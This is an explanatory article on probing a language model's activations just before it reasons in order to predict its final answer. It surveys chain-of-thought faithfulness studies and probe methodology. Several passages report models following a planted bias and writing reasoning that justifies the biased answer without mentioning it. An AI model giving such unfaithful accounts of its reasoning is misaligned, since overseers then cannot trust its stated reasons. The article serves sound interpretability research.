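# Reading a language model's final answer from its activations before it reasons

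## What it means to read an answer before the reasoning

A language model often writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it gives its final answer, which may be right or wrong. In many cases, a researcher can predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before it writes the first word of reasoning. This affects how far anyone should trust the CoT as an account of how the model got its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 recent papers on CoT in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and found that about 22% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects what the model computed.

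Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predict models' answers to questions such as whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. (It is, because Mbappé plays soccer, and going in studs up is a dangerous way to tackle.) The prompt gives four worked examples, then the question with two options, (A) and (B), one meaning yes and the other no, and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The model would normally continue with a sentence or two about the player and the action and then pick an option. Before it writes anything, the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the final colon. A probe, a small classifier trained on such activations, turns them into a score for "yes" against "no".

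Cox and colleagues fitted the probe on 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. On the sports questions, its AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across five models. The AUC is the chance that a question the model will answer "yes" gets a higher probe score than one it will answer "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe has to predict the model's answer, which is often wrong. The weakest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, got only 74% of the sports questions right. The probe also can't succeed by learning a preference for one letter, because the researchers shuffled which letter meant yes.

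### What is at the colon

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The colon is one token. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model), and passes it up through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as the shared channel between the model's parts. Some of those parts, the attention heads, bring in information from earlier tokens. Others, the multi-layer perceptrons, transform the information already at one position. By the upper layers, the vector at the colon can hold information from the player's name, the phrase "studs up" and the worked examples.

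The activations at this last token before the CoT are the pre-reasoning state. They depend only on the prompt, since no reasoning exists yet. Cox and colleagues let their models choose words with some randomness, so the same question could lead to different reasoning on different runs, but every run on that question started from the same state. At the colon, the model only has to produce the first word of the reasoning, perhaps the player's name, which doesn't require the state to contain an answer.

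The five models are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them to follow instructions but did not put them through reinforcement learning on long reasoning. They write a CoT when the prompt asks for one, and it is usually short. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, use the term "reasoning models" for models that reinforcement learning has trained to work through problems in a CoT. DeepSeek-R1's reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, not on the steps. Because this training favors reasoning that leads to correct answers, one might expect less of the answer to be in place at the colon, before the reasoning begins. Cox and colleagues tried one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and their probes did considerably worse on three of its four tasks. Results from small instruction-tuned models should not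 be applied to reasoning models without a new test.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose the probe gives "yes" a high score at the colon. The model then writes that Mbappé is a soccer player and that going in studs up is part of soccer, and answers yes. An observer might conclude any of the following:

- The final answer is predictable from the pre-reasoning state.
- The model has already computed an answer in that state.
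- This early answer causes the final one.
- The written reasoning misrepresents how the answer came about.

Predictability is the weakest of these claims. A good score on questions the probe has not seen is enough to establish it, and the sports result meets that standard.

Showing that a model has already computed its answer takes more than an accurate probe, because the probe can do some of the computation itself. If most sentences with soccer terms in a test set happen to get a "yes", a probe can learn that link from traces of the words in the activations, even if the model hasn't worked out whether any sentence is plausible. The usual check is a text baseline, a classifier that predicts the final answer from the words of the prompt alone. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, a probe on the reasoning model's pre-reasoning state reached an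 AUC of 0.664, but the text baseline reached 0.631, and the error ranges overlapped. At the same position in a model that had to decide without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 and the text baseline 0.621. The decision was clearly present in the activations of the model that answered directly, but there is little sign of it in the reasoning model before it reasons.

Decoding an early answer doesn't show that it affects what the model does next. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that later layers of a network may be unable to use information that a probe can decode. A probe's failure is also poor evidence that the information is missing. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, likewise distinguish what a probe can decode from what affects the model's behaviour. Even an early answer that later layers could use may have no effect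 on the final answer. The model might reach "yes" at the colon, then work through the facts about Mbappé and reach "yes" again from the written steps. The two answers would agree because both rest on the same knowledge of soccer.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to change the early answer and see whether the final one changes too. Cox and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering equally hard in unrelated directions. However, they steered at every token after the prompt, including the ones that state the final answer, so some of the effect may have come from steering those tokens directly. If an early answer has formed and influences the final one, the text in between is post-hoc reasoning.

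Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al.) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they led to it. The explanation need not report every internal computation. If the early "yes" came from the model's information about Mbappé and about tackling, and the CoT then cites those two facts, it gives the right reasons even though the model reached the answer first. The CoT is a rationalization only if something else produced the answer. Showing that requires evidence of what produced it, and neither a probe score nor a flipped answer provides that evidence.

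### The behavioural tests of 2023

Researchers first studied these questions by changing the model's input and observing its answers. Much of the later work followed the approach of two papers from 2023.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned it. In one version, the prompt opened with solved multiple-choice questions whose options had been reordered so that the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. When the bias pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to the summary by Barez and colleagues, and the models justified the wrong option in their chain of thought without mentioning the bias.

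*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Turpin co-authored, gives an example from a question about oil spills. With a neutral prompt, GPT-3.5 argued that spilled oil reduces the nutrients available to plants. With a prompt that favoured the other option, it argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. Chua, Rees and colleagues also read 1,040 answers that had gone along with a bias. For most kinds of bias, none of the answers mentioned it, and in the original GPT-3.5 the highest rate for any kind was 4%. Reading the reasoning closely would often not have helped either. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 27% of all GPT-3.5's responses under bias gave the wrong answer that the bias favoured, but with logically coherent reasoning. Reasoning models have since done better on such tests, though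 far from perfectly.

The bias changed the answer and the explanation left it out, which is good evidence of misrepresentation, at least in those models. It is much weaker evidence about when the answer was determined, because two different processes would produce the same text. The bias could have fixed the answer as "(A)" at the colon, with the whole CoT then written to fit. It could equally have swayed one judgement after another during the reasoning, with no early answer.

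Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the model's reasoning but not the question. They mainly tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks, collecting 100 samples of reasoning per problem, typically about four sentences each. They cut each sample off after every sentence, starting from no reasoning, and asked for the single most likely answer each time. An answer obtained this way is a forced answer. If it matched the answer the model gave after its full reasoning, they counted the remaining steps as post-hoc. This use of the term is looser because it does not require an early answer to have influenced anything.

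In a second test, the researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the original model's reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. One problem asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. After the altered sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it plainly used the text in this case.

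The table shows the results by task. The last two columns show how often the interference changed the answer, averaged over the places where it occurred.

| Task | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
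| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the three science tasks, the model's answer with the full CoT differed from its answer with no CoT less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, it differed more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, the reasoning barely improved accuracy, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA, so a model can evidently follow its reasoning without getting better answers from it. Replacing the CoT with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no CoT, and paraphrasing the CoT barely reduced accuracy, so neither the extra computing time nor a code hidden in the wording seems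 to explain why CoT helps.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. They suspected that the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning. This trend has not held up well as a general rule. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that a habit of choosing one letter will make a model give the same answer with and without reasoning, and corrects for this. The corrected measure follows accuracy so closely (R² = 0.74, in a later summary) that it may be measuring ability. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on their written steps on a task where direct answers are no better than chance.

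All of this is indirect evidence about the model's internal state. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the CoT was faithful to the real reasoning process, because they had no separate way to see that process. Forcing an answer makes the model run a new computation on a prompt that now demands one. If the forced answer matches the final answer, this shows that the model could do without the reasoning, but not that it already had the answer when it began to reason. Cox and colleagues point out a different problem with the test that inserts mistakes. On an easy question, a capable model given a faulty argument must either contradict the argument or give an answer it can recognize as wrong. A user would probably want the model to contradict the argument, but the test counts this against the model.

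Cox and colleagues ran forced answers alongside their probes, and in most cases the two agreed. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The larger of the two exceptions was Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, where the probe at the colon had an AUC of 0.96 but the ellipsis changed 52% of a sample of 50 correct answers, about what random guessing would do. The same model got 78% of the sports questions right without reasoning when the worked examples in the prompt also contained no reasoning. The ellipsis test therefore probably measured partly how the model responds when a prompt breaks its own pattern, which makes this kind of forced answer a poor guide to what the activations at the colon contained.

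## How to fit and score a probe at the last token before reasoning

A probe avoids this problem because it uses activations from an ordinary run, in which the model goes on to reason as the prompt asks. The researcher collects the model's answers to several hundred questions, saves the activations from just before the reasoning began, finds a direction that separates the activations for "yes" answers from those for "no" answers, and tests it on new questions. Several choices in this procedure affect what the score means.

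Cox and colleagues did this with five open models: Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). Each of their four tasks has 500 training and 500 test questions, all with yes-or-no answers.

| Task | What the model judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period | During the bombardment of Iwo Jima, Ralph speaks into his iPhone |
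| Logical Deduction | Whether a statement fits a described order | The blue book is right of the orange one, which is right of the black one. Is the black book leftmost? |
| Social Chemistry | Whether an action is appropriate | "Keeping things clean" |
| Sports Understanding | Whether a sentence about sports is plausible | Mbappé going in studs up |

### Collecting answers and activations

The model first writes out its reasoning and answer for every question. A program then finds the final "(A)" or "(B)" in each response and converts it to yes or no, because the order of the options varies between questions. The probe has to predict this yes-or-no label.

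The labels contain some noise because the models choose words partly at random (Cox and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7). If a model would answer yes to a question in seven runs out of ten, that question has a 30% chance of being labeled "no", although the state at the colon is the same in every run. No probe can predict which answer the model happened to give in the recorded run, so the AUC can fall short of 1 even if the probe perfectly estimates the model's probability of answering yes. Sampling several responses to each question and using the majority answer as the label would reduce the noise.

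A researcher who instead keeps several responses to one question as separate examples has to put them all in the training set or all in the test set. The responses share exactly the same vector at the colon, so dividing them between the sets would test the probe on its own training data. Data for probes at later tokens should also be split by question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this because the states within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

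The researcher has to leave out responses that never reach a readable answer. This can change the test set considerably when the model reasons at length. Han and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 4,096 tokens per question. It reached a final letter on 670 of 1,000 general exam questions, but on only 15 of 198 graduate-level science questions, too few to analyse. The questions a model answers within such a limit are probably the easier ones, where an early answer is more likely.

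The researcher passes the prompt through the model and saves the residual stream at the last token after each layer. For Gemma 2 9B, that gives 42 vectors of 3,584 numbers per question. The researcher can also save these vectors after the model has responded, by passing the prompt and the finished response through it together. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used this second method to test whether reasoning models decide, before they start thinking, to use a software tool. Both methods give the same vectors because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the response can't affect the vectors at the end of the prompt.

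### Two averages and a score

Cox and colleagues used a difference-of-means probe, which requires only averages. For a given layer, they averaged the stored vectors of the training questions that the model answered "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = (mean of the "yes" states) − (mean of the "no" states)

The vector w points from the typical "no" state towards the typical "yes" state. The score of a new state x is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

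score(x) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Here x · w is the sum of the products of matching components, and |x| is the length of x. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means "yes" is more likely.

Suppose the vectors had two components instead of 3,584. Two training questions that ended in "yes" have the states (5, 4) and (3, 6), and two that ended in "no" have (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so w is (3, 4), which has length 5. A test state of (0, 5) then scores 20/25, or 0.8, and a test state of (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6.

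To get the AUC, the researcher compares every "yes" question in the test set with every "no" question. Say that three questions the model answered "yes" score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three it answered "no" score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs. The scores 0.8 and 0.6 each beat all three "no" scores, while 0.3 beats 0.2 and 0.1 but loses to 0.5. The "yes" question wins eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

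This calculation needs no cutoff between "yes" and "no", which is useful because the natural cutoff may be in the wrong place. All six scores in the example are positive, so a cutoff of 0 would label every question "yes" and get half of them wrong, even though the ranking is nearly perfect. The same can happen with real activations if they share a large common component. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe with a high AUC can still give badly wrong probabilities, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

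The AUC is also useful when one label is much more common than the other. In the conversations used for *Why2Speak*, the right decision is to intervene at only about 13% of the points tested. A classifier that always predicted silence would be about 87% accurate, but its AUC would be 0.5.

### Which answer to predict

The probe's target should be the answer the model goes on to give, even if that answer is wrong. Whether the model has an early answer is a question about its behaviour, and a probe trained on correct answers might instead pick up knowledge the model has but doesn't use.

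When the model is usually right, it is hard to tell from the overall AUC whether a probe predicts the model's answer or the correct one. Gemma 2 9B answers 89% of the sports questions correctly after reasoning, so the two labels differ on only about 55 of the 500 test questions. Scoring the probe separately on the model's mistakes makes the difference easier to see. Han and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B on exam questions with four options. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, their probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. They read the activations during the model's thinking, so their figures don't apply to the last prompt token, but the same check would work there.

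Some probes predict whether the model will be right rather than what it will answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that correctness is predictable within the first few tokens of reasoning. This doesn't show that the activations already contain an answer, since they may contain only signs that the question is hard.

Predicting the meaning of the answer instead of its letter also has a drawback. If a model encoded its early answer only as a letter, a probe for "yes" would miss it, because shuffling the options makes each letter mean "yes" on half the questions and "no" on the rest. A second probe trained on the letters would show whether the model does this.

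### Which token and which layer

At the last prompt token, the model has had access to the whole question but has not yet written any reasoning. An activation recorded earlier, say at the word "up" in "studs up", can't reflect the answer options that follow, while one recorded later may contain the answer because the reasoning has already revealed it. Chat software often adds markers after the user's text, including one that opens the thinking in some reasoning models, so the last prompt token may not be the last one the user typed. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore recorded the first thinking token and the position just before it separately.

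The layer is harder to choose in advance. In early layers, the model has done little to combine the parts of the question, and the last layer is used to predict the first word of the reasoning. The best layers for reading a final answer tend to be in between. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), which probes the first few tokens of the reasoning, settles on layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 21 of 28 in another.

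Cox and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer, calculated each one's AUC on the 500 test questions, and reported the highest. By this description, the test questions helped to choose the layer, which makes the reported AUC slightly optimistic because the best layer does best partly by luck. With 500 test questions divided evenly between "yes" and "no", the standard error is about 0.014 for an AUC near 0.9 and about 0.023 for one near 0.7. Neighbouring layers tend to do well or badly on the same questions, so taking the best of a few dozen probably raises the reported AUC by a few hundredths at most. An error of that size matters little for an AUC of 0.96, but it could account for a small gap between two models.

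Studies have avoided this problem in several ways. *Why2Speak* compared layers using only its training data and opened the test set after choosing one. Han and colleagues specified two layers of Qwen3-8B before collecting any results. Esakkiraja and colleagues picked the best layer from a sweep but also reported the average over layers, which selection can't inflate.

### Types of probe

The main alternative to the difference of means is logistic regression. It learns a weight for each component of the vector and a constant b, and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

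P("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

*Why2Speak* and *Therefore I am. I Think* both use probes of this kind. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains when they have an advantage over the difference of means. The difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression is fitted to separate the individual examples. Suppose one component averages 2 points higher for "yes" but varies by 10 from question to question, perhaps with the sport, and another averages 1 point higher and hardly varies. The difference of means gives the first component twice the weight of the second, so the first component's variation dominates the score. Logistic regression can give the second component more weight.

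This flexibility leads to overfitting. With 3,584 weights and 500 examples, logistic regression can usually separate the training questions perfectly, however the researcher labels them. Researchers limit overfitting by penalizing large weights, and they ignore the score on the training data.

The evidence on whether the difference of means or logistic regression works better is mixed, and comes from probes for other targets. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds little difference in AUC between the two, except on one unfamiliar style of text, where the difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.07 on average. The difference of means also seems to give a more stable direction. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions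 fitted to separate halves of the data, where an agreement of 1 means the directions are identical. On English text, with activations from the last token, the agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression in one model, and 0.88 and 0.68 in another. The ranking might change with other layers or a different penalty.

Stability is important if the researcher wants to steer with the direction as well as read from it, as Cox and colleagues did with w. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark proposed using the difference of means as a probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), where they called it "mass-mean probing". They found that it identified directions for true and false statements better than other linear probes did. It is a sensible default for a study that will also steer. If it scores near chance, a logistic probe is worth trying before concluding that the answer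 isn't in the activations.

Both types read only one token, so they can miss useful information that the model may have stored elsewhere in the prompt, such as at the end of the question, and may retrieve only when needed. An attention-pooling probe reads many tokens. It learns a vector q, gives each token a weight that grows with the match between q and that token's state, and averages the states using those weights. A linear layer then turns the average into a score for each answer.

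*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared an attention probe with a linear probe on single tokens. Both probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to four-option exam questions from points throughout its reasoning. The attention probe was right 88% of the time and the linear probe 32%, a little above chance. This doesn't show that linear probes fail at the last prompt token, because the linear probe had to work at every position in a long text, including tokens where the model didn't need to represent its answer. Pooling also makes the result harder to interpret, since the attention probe may combine information that the model never combined in one place.

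All these probes assume that the possible answers are the same for every question. Han and colleagues needed something else for a synthetic task in which the candidates differ from one question to the next. They represented each candidate k by a vector aₖ, taken from the same layer of the same model, and scored it with

sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ)

The probe learns the matrices U and V, which reduce the state and the candidate to four numbers each. It predicts the candidate with the highest score. This low-rank scorer has 20,480 parameters for a model whose vectors have 2,560 components.

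They kept the probe small so that it could do little computation itself. To check whether its size limited its accuracy, they trained four probes of increasing size on states from before the reasoning, up to a network with 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 96%, but on new questions it stayed between 16% and 19%, about what guessing would give (17.6%). The larger probes had only memorized their examples. The experiment shows that a probe can score well on its training questions without being able to predict answers to new ones. It doesn't prove that small probes are always enough, because those states may not have contained the answer.

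Training can also fail. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments on the synthetic task, some attention probes ended with a higher training error than they started with, and the team chose not to calculate accuracy from them. A probe that can't fit its training data can't show whether the information is present, so a researcher should check the training error before reporting a score near chance.

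### Forcing an answer instead

Forcing an answer requires no probe or training data. Boppana and colleagues forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 by inserting the marker that ends its thinking, followed by the start of an answer field, so that the next token should be a letter. They converted the model's scores for A, B, C and D into probabilities. On a yes/no task, the probability of "yes" can serve as a score, and its AUC can be compared directly with that of a probe on the same questions.

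Unlike a probe with fixed classes, the method also works when there is no fixed list of answers to choose from. Sarfati and colleagues used it on a model that forecasts world events in a few words of free text.

Forcing the model to answer can overstate how much of the answer was present at the colon, because it triggers new computation. A probe at the colon uses one vector from one layer, while a model forced to answer can use activations from every layer at every earlier token, and it processes the added words before answering.

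The error can also go the other way, because the interruption puts the model in a situation it rarely encounters. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers did worse than probes in small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and suggested that the abrupt end of the thinking was the cause. The wording of the prompt also matters. Cox and colleagues expected their ellipsis prompt to be easier for the model than one with no reasoning anywhere, because the worked examples still showed it how to reason. The result for Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions suggests that the ellipsis prompt isn't always easier.

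*Why2Speak* reports an extreme case. At moments when Qwen3-8B should stay silent, it intervenes 23% of the time if it reasons first and 99% of the time if it has to decide without reasoning. Forced answers from this model would be "intervene" almost every time, and would often differ from its final decisions. They would reflect how the model behaves without reasoning, and would reveal almost nothing about what it had represented before the reasoning began.

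## What else a high or low probe score can mean

A high AUC at the last prompt token shows that something in the activations correlates with the final answer. That could be an early answer, the topic of the question, its difficulty, or the word the model is about to write, and each of these needs its own test.

### The wording of the prompt

In the Anachronisms question about Ralph at Iwo Jima, the word "iPhone" is a strong clue, because a set of questions about anachronisms probably contains many modern devices in old settings. A probe could learn to answer "yes" from traces of such words alone. Cox and colleagues' probes reached an AUC of at least 0.988 on this task in all five models. The researchers reported no text baseline, so we don't know how much of that score the vocabulary alone would give.

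The usual text baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts of the words in a prompt, and often of two-word phrases, weighted so that those found in few other prompts count for more. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this classifier and a constant guess of the most common label. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes at the last prompt token with four baselines, including a probe on the average of the text's input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its layers process them. This baseline can use what the embeddings encode, such as that an iPhone is a kind of phone, but not anything the layers work out by combining words.

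In *Why2Speak*, where a model decides whether to speak or stay silent, the probe on the pre-reasoning state barely beat the text baseline (an AUC of 0.664 against 0.631). Many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue, while the moments for speaking came from purpose-built scenarios, so a probe on the mixture could have learned to tell the two sources apart. *Why2Speak* therefore tests the probe within one type of scenario at a time, and finds that the mixed data overstate how much of the decision is present before the reasoning. The AUC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 only at the end.

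The probe could probably have found a decision before the reasoning if the model had made one, since the same kind of probe reached 0.997 at that position in a version of the model fine-tuned to output the decision directly.

A model may still have an early answer when a text baseline matches the probe, because the model may be relying on the same words as the baseline. Suppose a model judges every action that involves stealing to be inappropriate as soon as it has read the prompt. It has an early answer, and a classifier that has learned the word "stealing" will predict that answer as well as a probe will. Matching scores therefore neither support nor rule out an early answer.

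The comparison also depends on the test data. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) predicts how robust a reasoning model's answers are. A TF-IDF model ranked 34 test problems almost as well as the probe did, so on those problems alone the probe would have looked redundant. On a larger set of held-out olympiad problems, the TF-IDF model fitted the target much worse than the probe, at 0.603 against 0.78.

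A stronger text classifier isn't always a better control. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a small model's activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether it would answer logic questions correctly. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a TF-IDF classifier on the same text and 0.770 for DeBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned for the task. A capable enough text classifier could answer the questions itself and so predict the answers of any model that usually gets them right. Its success would not be evidence about the activations. A weak baseline is more informative, and a set of questions whose words don't predict the answer is better still.

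### A probe that does the work itself

Part of the computation may take place in the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The paper proposes measuring this with a control task, which has random labels that a probe can learn only by memorizing.

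Their main example was labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real labels, at 97.3%, but it was also 92.8% accurate on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, didn't reliably raise the network's selectivity, but shrinking it to ten hidden units did.

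Control tasks have a weakness too, because the random labels for "cat" and "dog" depend only on which word it is, and the activations encode that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that looked unselective because it was 74.48% accurate on such a control task, although other tests in the same paper suggest the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations.

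The method needs adapting for final answers, because no prompt occurs twice. If a researcher shuffles the labels across prompts, a probe can't memorize anything that helps with new prompts, so its AUC should be close to 0.5. A higher score points to a leak between the training and test sets, but this test doesn't measure what the probe can compute. To measure that, the researcher has to attach the random labels to something that recurs. In the sports questions, they could give each athlete a random label and check whether a probe reproduces these labels on new sentences about the same athletes. If it does, a probe trained on the real answers could also have learned which athletes usually get a "yes". Putting all of an athlete's sentences in the same set, either training or test, removes this shortcut.

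*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* addresses a similar shortcut inside the CoT. Its probes predict which states from the reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. States from early positions do so more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the position. To control for this, the study also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. The position never varies for probes that read the colon, but they could still predict the answer from the length of the prompt or the template of the question.

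Linear probes are popular partly because there is so little they can compute. The sports questions show what this means in practice, since they ask, in effect, whether the athlete's sport matches the sport of the action. Suppose there are only two sports, all four combinations are equally common, and the vector at the colon records the athlete's sport and the action's sport separately. A linear probe can only add a score for the athlete (a₁ or a₂) to a score for the action (b₁ or b₂):

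| Athlete | Action | Plausible? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | Soccer | Yes | a₁ + b₁ |
| Basketball | Basketball | Yes | a₂ + b₂ |
| Soccer | Basketball | No | a₁ + b₂ |
| Basketball | Soccer | No | a₂ + b₁ |

The two plausible sentences have the same total score as the two implausible ones, whatever the weights are. If one plausible sentence scores above both implausible ones, the other must score below both, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. To do better, the probe needs a vector in which the model has already compared the two sports. A classifier that adds up word scores fails for the same reason, but a neural network would not, because it can make the comparison itself.

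Real questions are not this neatly balanced, and a text baseline would measure the imbalance. But if the sports questions are close to balanced, the AUC of 0.96 on them for Gemma 2 9B is better evidence of computation in the model than its 0.999 on Anachronisms, where single words may be enough to predict the answer.

### A concept close to the answer

The probe may also have found something related to the answer rather than the answer itself. Cox and colleagues examined this by unembedding their probe directions. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers multiplied the probe direction w and its opposite, −w, by this matrix and, for each, listed the five highest-scoring tokens made up of letters.

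Some of the results are easy to interpret. On Anachronisms, the "yes" direction in Gemma 2 9B favoured "impossible". On Social Chemistry, the "no" directions in the Qwen models favoured words such as "unacceptable", "inappropriate" and "prohibited". In the larger Gemma model, the "no" direction for Logical Deduction favoured "wrong". Cox and colleagues conclude that the probes pick up general concepts, such as plausibility, rather than a label like "my answer is A". They think such a concept can reasonably be called the early answer if an observer can infer from it what the model will say.

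The evidence is patchy, however. Many of the tokens are fragments such as "awtextra" and "vorschaubild". A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUC of 1.000 on Anachronisms, but its top five tokens for "yes" were "alic", "fold", "atatype", "abouts" and "unami". Among 200 tokens, a few relevant words could appear by chance. Producing the same lists for random directions would show how many to expect.

If the probe detects a concept such as "impossible" rather than the answer, the case for an early answer is somewhat weaker, because recognizing that an iPhone is impossible in 1945 is part of understanding the question. The difference hardly matters on this task, where the step from "impossible" to "yes, it contains an anachronism" is trivial. It matters more when the same concept can lead to different answers. A researcher can create such cases by rewording the question. For example, if the question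 asks whether the sentence is historically consistent, "impossible" goes with "no". If a probe trained on the original questions still gives the iPhone sentence a high score, it is tracking the concept.

*Why2Speak* reports a case where a probe could read a related property but not the decision itself. Each scenario contained one of five kinds of gap in the conversation, such as a factual error or a missing definition. Before the reasoning, a probe identified the kind of gap with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with 0.20 for guessing and about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations at the same position held hardly any sign of whether the model would speak. *Why2Speak* interprets the first result mainly as evidence that the model has understood its input.

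A probe trained to predict the model's answer can accidentally learn to predict the correct answer instead. Kirin trained a probe to predict whether the model would choose true, false or unknown. About 88% of the model's readable answers were correct, so the model's choice and the correct option usually matched during training. On the 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's choice only 17.4%. Han and colleagues found the opposite on exam questions, where their probe followed the model's wrong answers.

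### Success instead of an answer

A probe that predicts whether the model will be right can also score well before the reasoning begins. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) had two models attempt maths problems with a CoT. For each model and problem set, they collected 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems, half of them solved correctly. A probe with three hidden layers predicted success from the last prompt token. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on BERT, a language model that received only the text.

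| Model | Problems | Probe accuracy (%) | BERT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA (algebra) | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese school maths | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA (algebra) | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese school maths | 67.1 | 65.5 |

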